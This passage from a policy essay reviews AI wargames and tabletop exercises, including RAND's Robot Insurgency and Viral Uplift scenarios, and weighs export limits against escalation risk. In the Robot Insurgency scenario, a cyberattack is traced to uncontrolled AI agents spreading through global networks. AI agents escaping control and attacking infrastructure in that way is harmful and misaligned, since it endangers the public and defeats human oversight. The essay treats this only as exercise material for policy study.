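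These players disagreed about the size and nature of the loss as much as about its probability. Telling them to plan for the worst would not have united them, because some thought the worst case was Chinese dominance and others thought it was a catastrophe that a race would make more likely. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage, but the players who most feared such an advantage also felt they had the least time to collect evidence.

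The players also advocated investment and looser energy rules to remove bottlenecks for American companies, and wanted a framework for working with those companies. Racing is often the natural choice for a group that distrusts its rival and does not want a war, and in the exercise's scenario an American company seemed to be winning.

Doubt about who was responsible mattered as much in another scenario, Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a massive cyberattack on the United States that the government at first could not trace. At that stage, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. About a week later in the game, investigators attributed the attack to uncontrolled AI agents spreading through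 the world's networks.

A response that suits one culprit could be disastrous if another was responsible. If officials gave China a 60 percent chance of being behind such an attack, retaliating would mean accepting a 40 percent chance of attacking a nuclear power over something it did not do, possibly while the real attacker kept spreading. Players asked for measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible: faster analysis of AI models, secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They thought the United States had not yet built the capabilities for such a plan. Most of these measures are forms of hardening, and the players chose them without using a formal rule.

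Exercises on other dangers found similar gaps in information. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a biological misuse scenario that RAND ran ten times with 119 participants. Its proposals include monitoring how dangerous capabilities spread, detecting outbreaks early, and expanding intelligence and counterintelligence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials. During the crisis, governments depended on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. A government that would struggle to get facts from a company on its own side should not expect to learn much from a rival's laboratory during a confrontation.

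The Day After exercises can't show whether ambiguity made players bolder or more cautious. To test that, RAND would have to run one version in which players knew the odds and another in which they did not, but every group in Robot Insurgency faced the same scenario. The players also knew that no real lives were at stake. Smith and colleagues present the exercises as a way to find out what questions officials would ask, and leave judgements about the best policy until they have many more runs.

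The lessons from Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game about AI rivalry, are more pessimistic. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It describes AI races as destabilising and international cooperation as crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. Running the games lets facilitators see patterns that no single player can, though facilitators also help to create those patterns.

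TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose 12 players included former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China. Although this is one of the milder forms of prevention, the moderator told the players that it had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That increase was the moderator's judgement, so the game is better evidence of what players will try than of what China would do.

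The moderator's warning still applies to the running example. The export limit considered earlier carried no risk of escalation and beat waiting once *p* exceeded 0.20. If the limit has even a 2 percent chance of starting a conflict that costs 100, it beats waiting only when *p* exceeds 0.30, the same threshold as for a strike at the best estimate of *q*. A 4 percent chance would remove the limit's advantage over waiting in the worst case, when *p* is 0.40.
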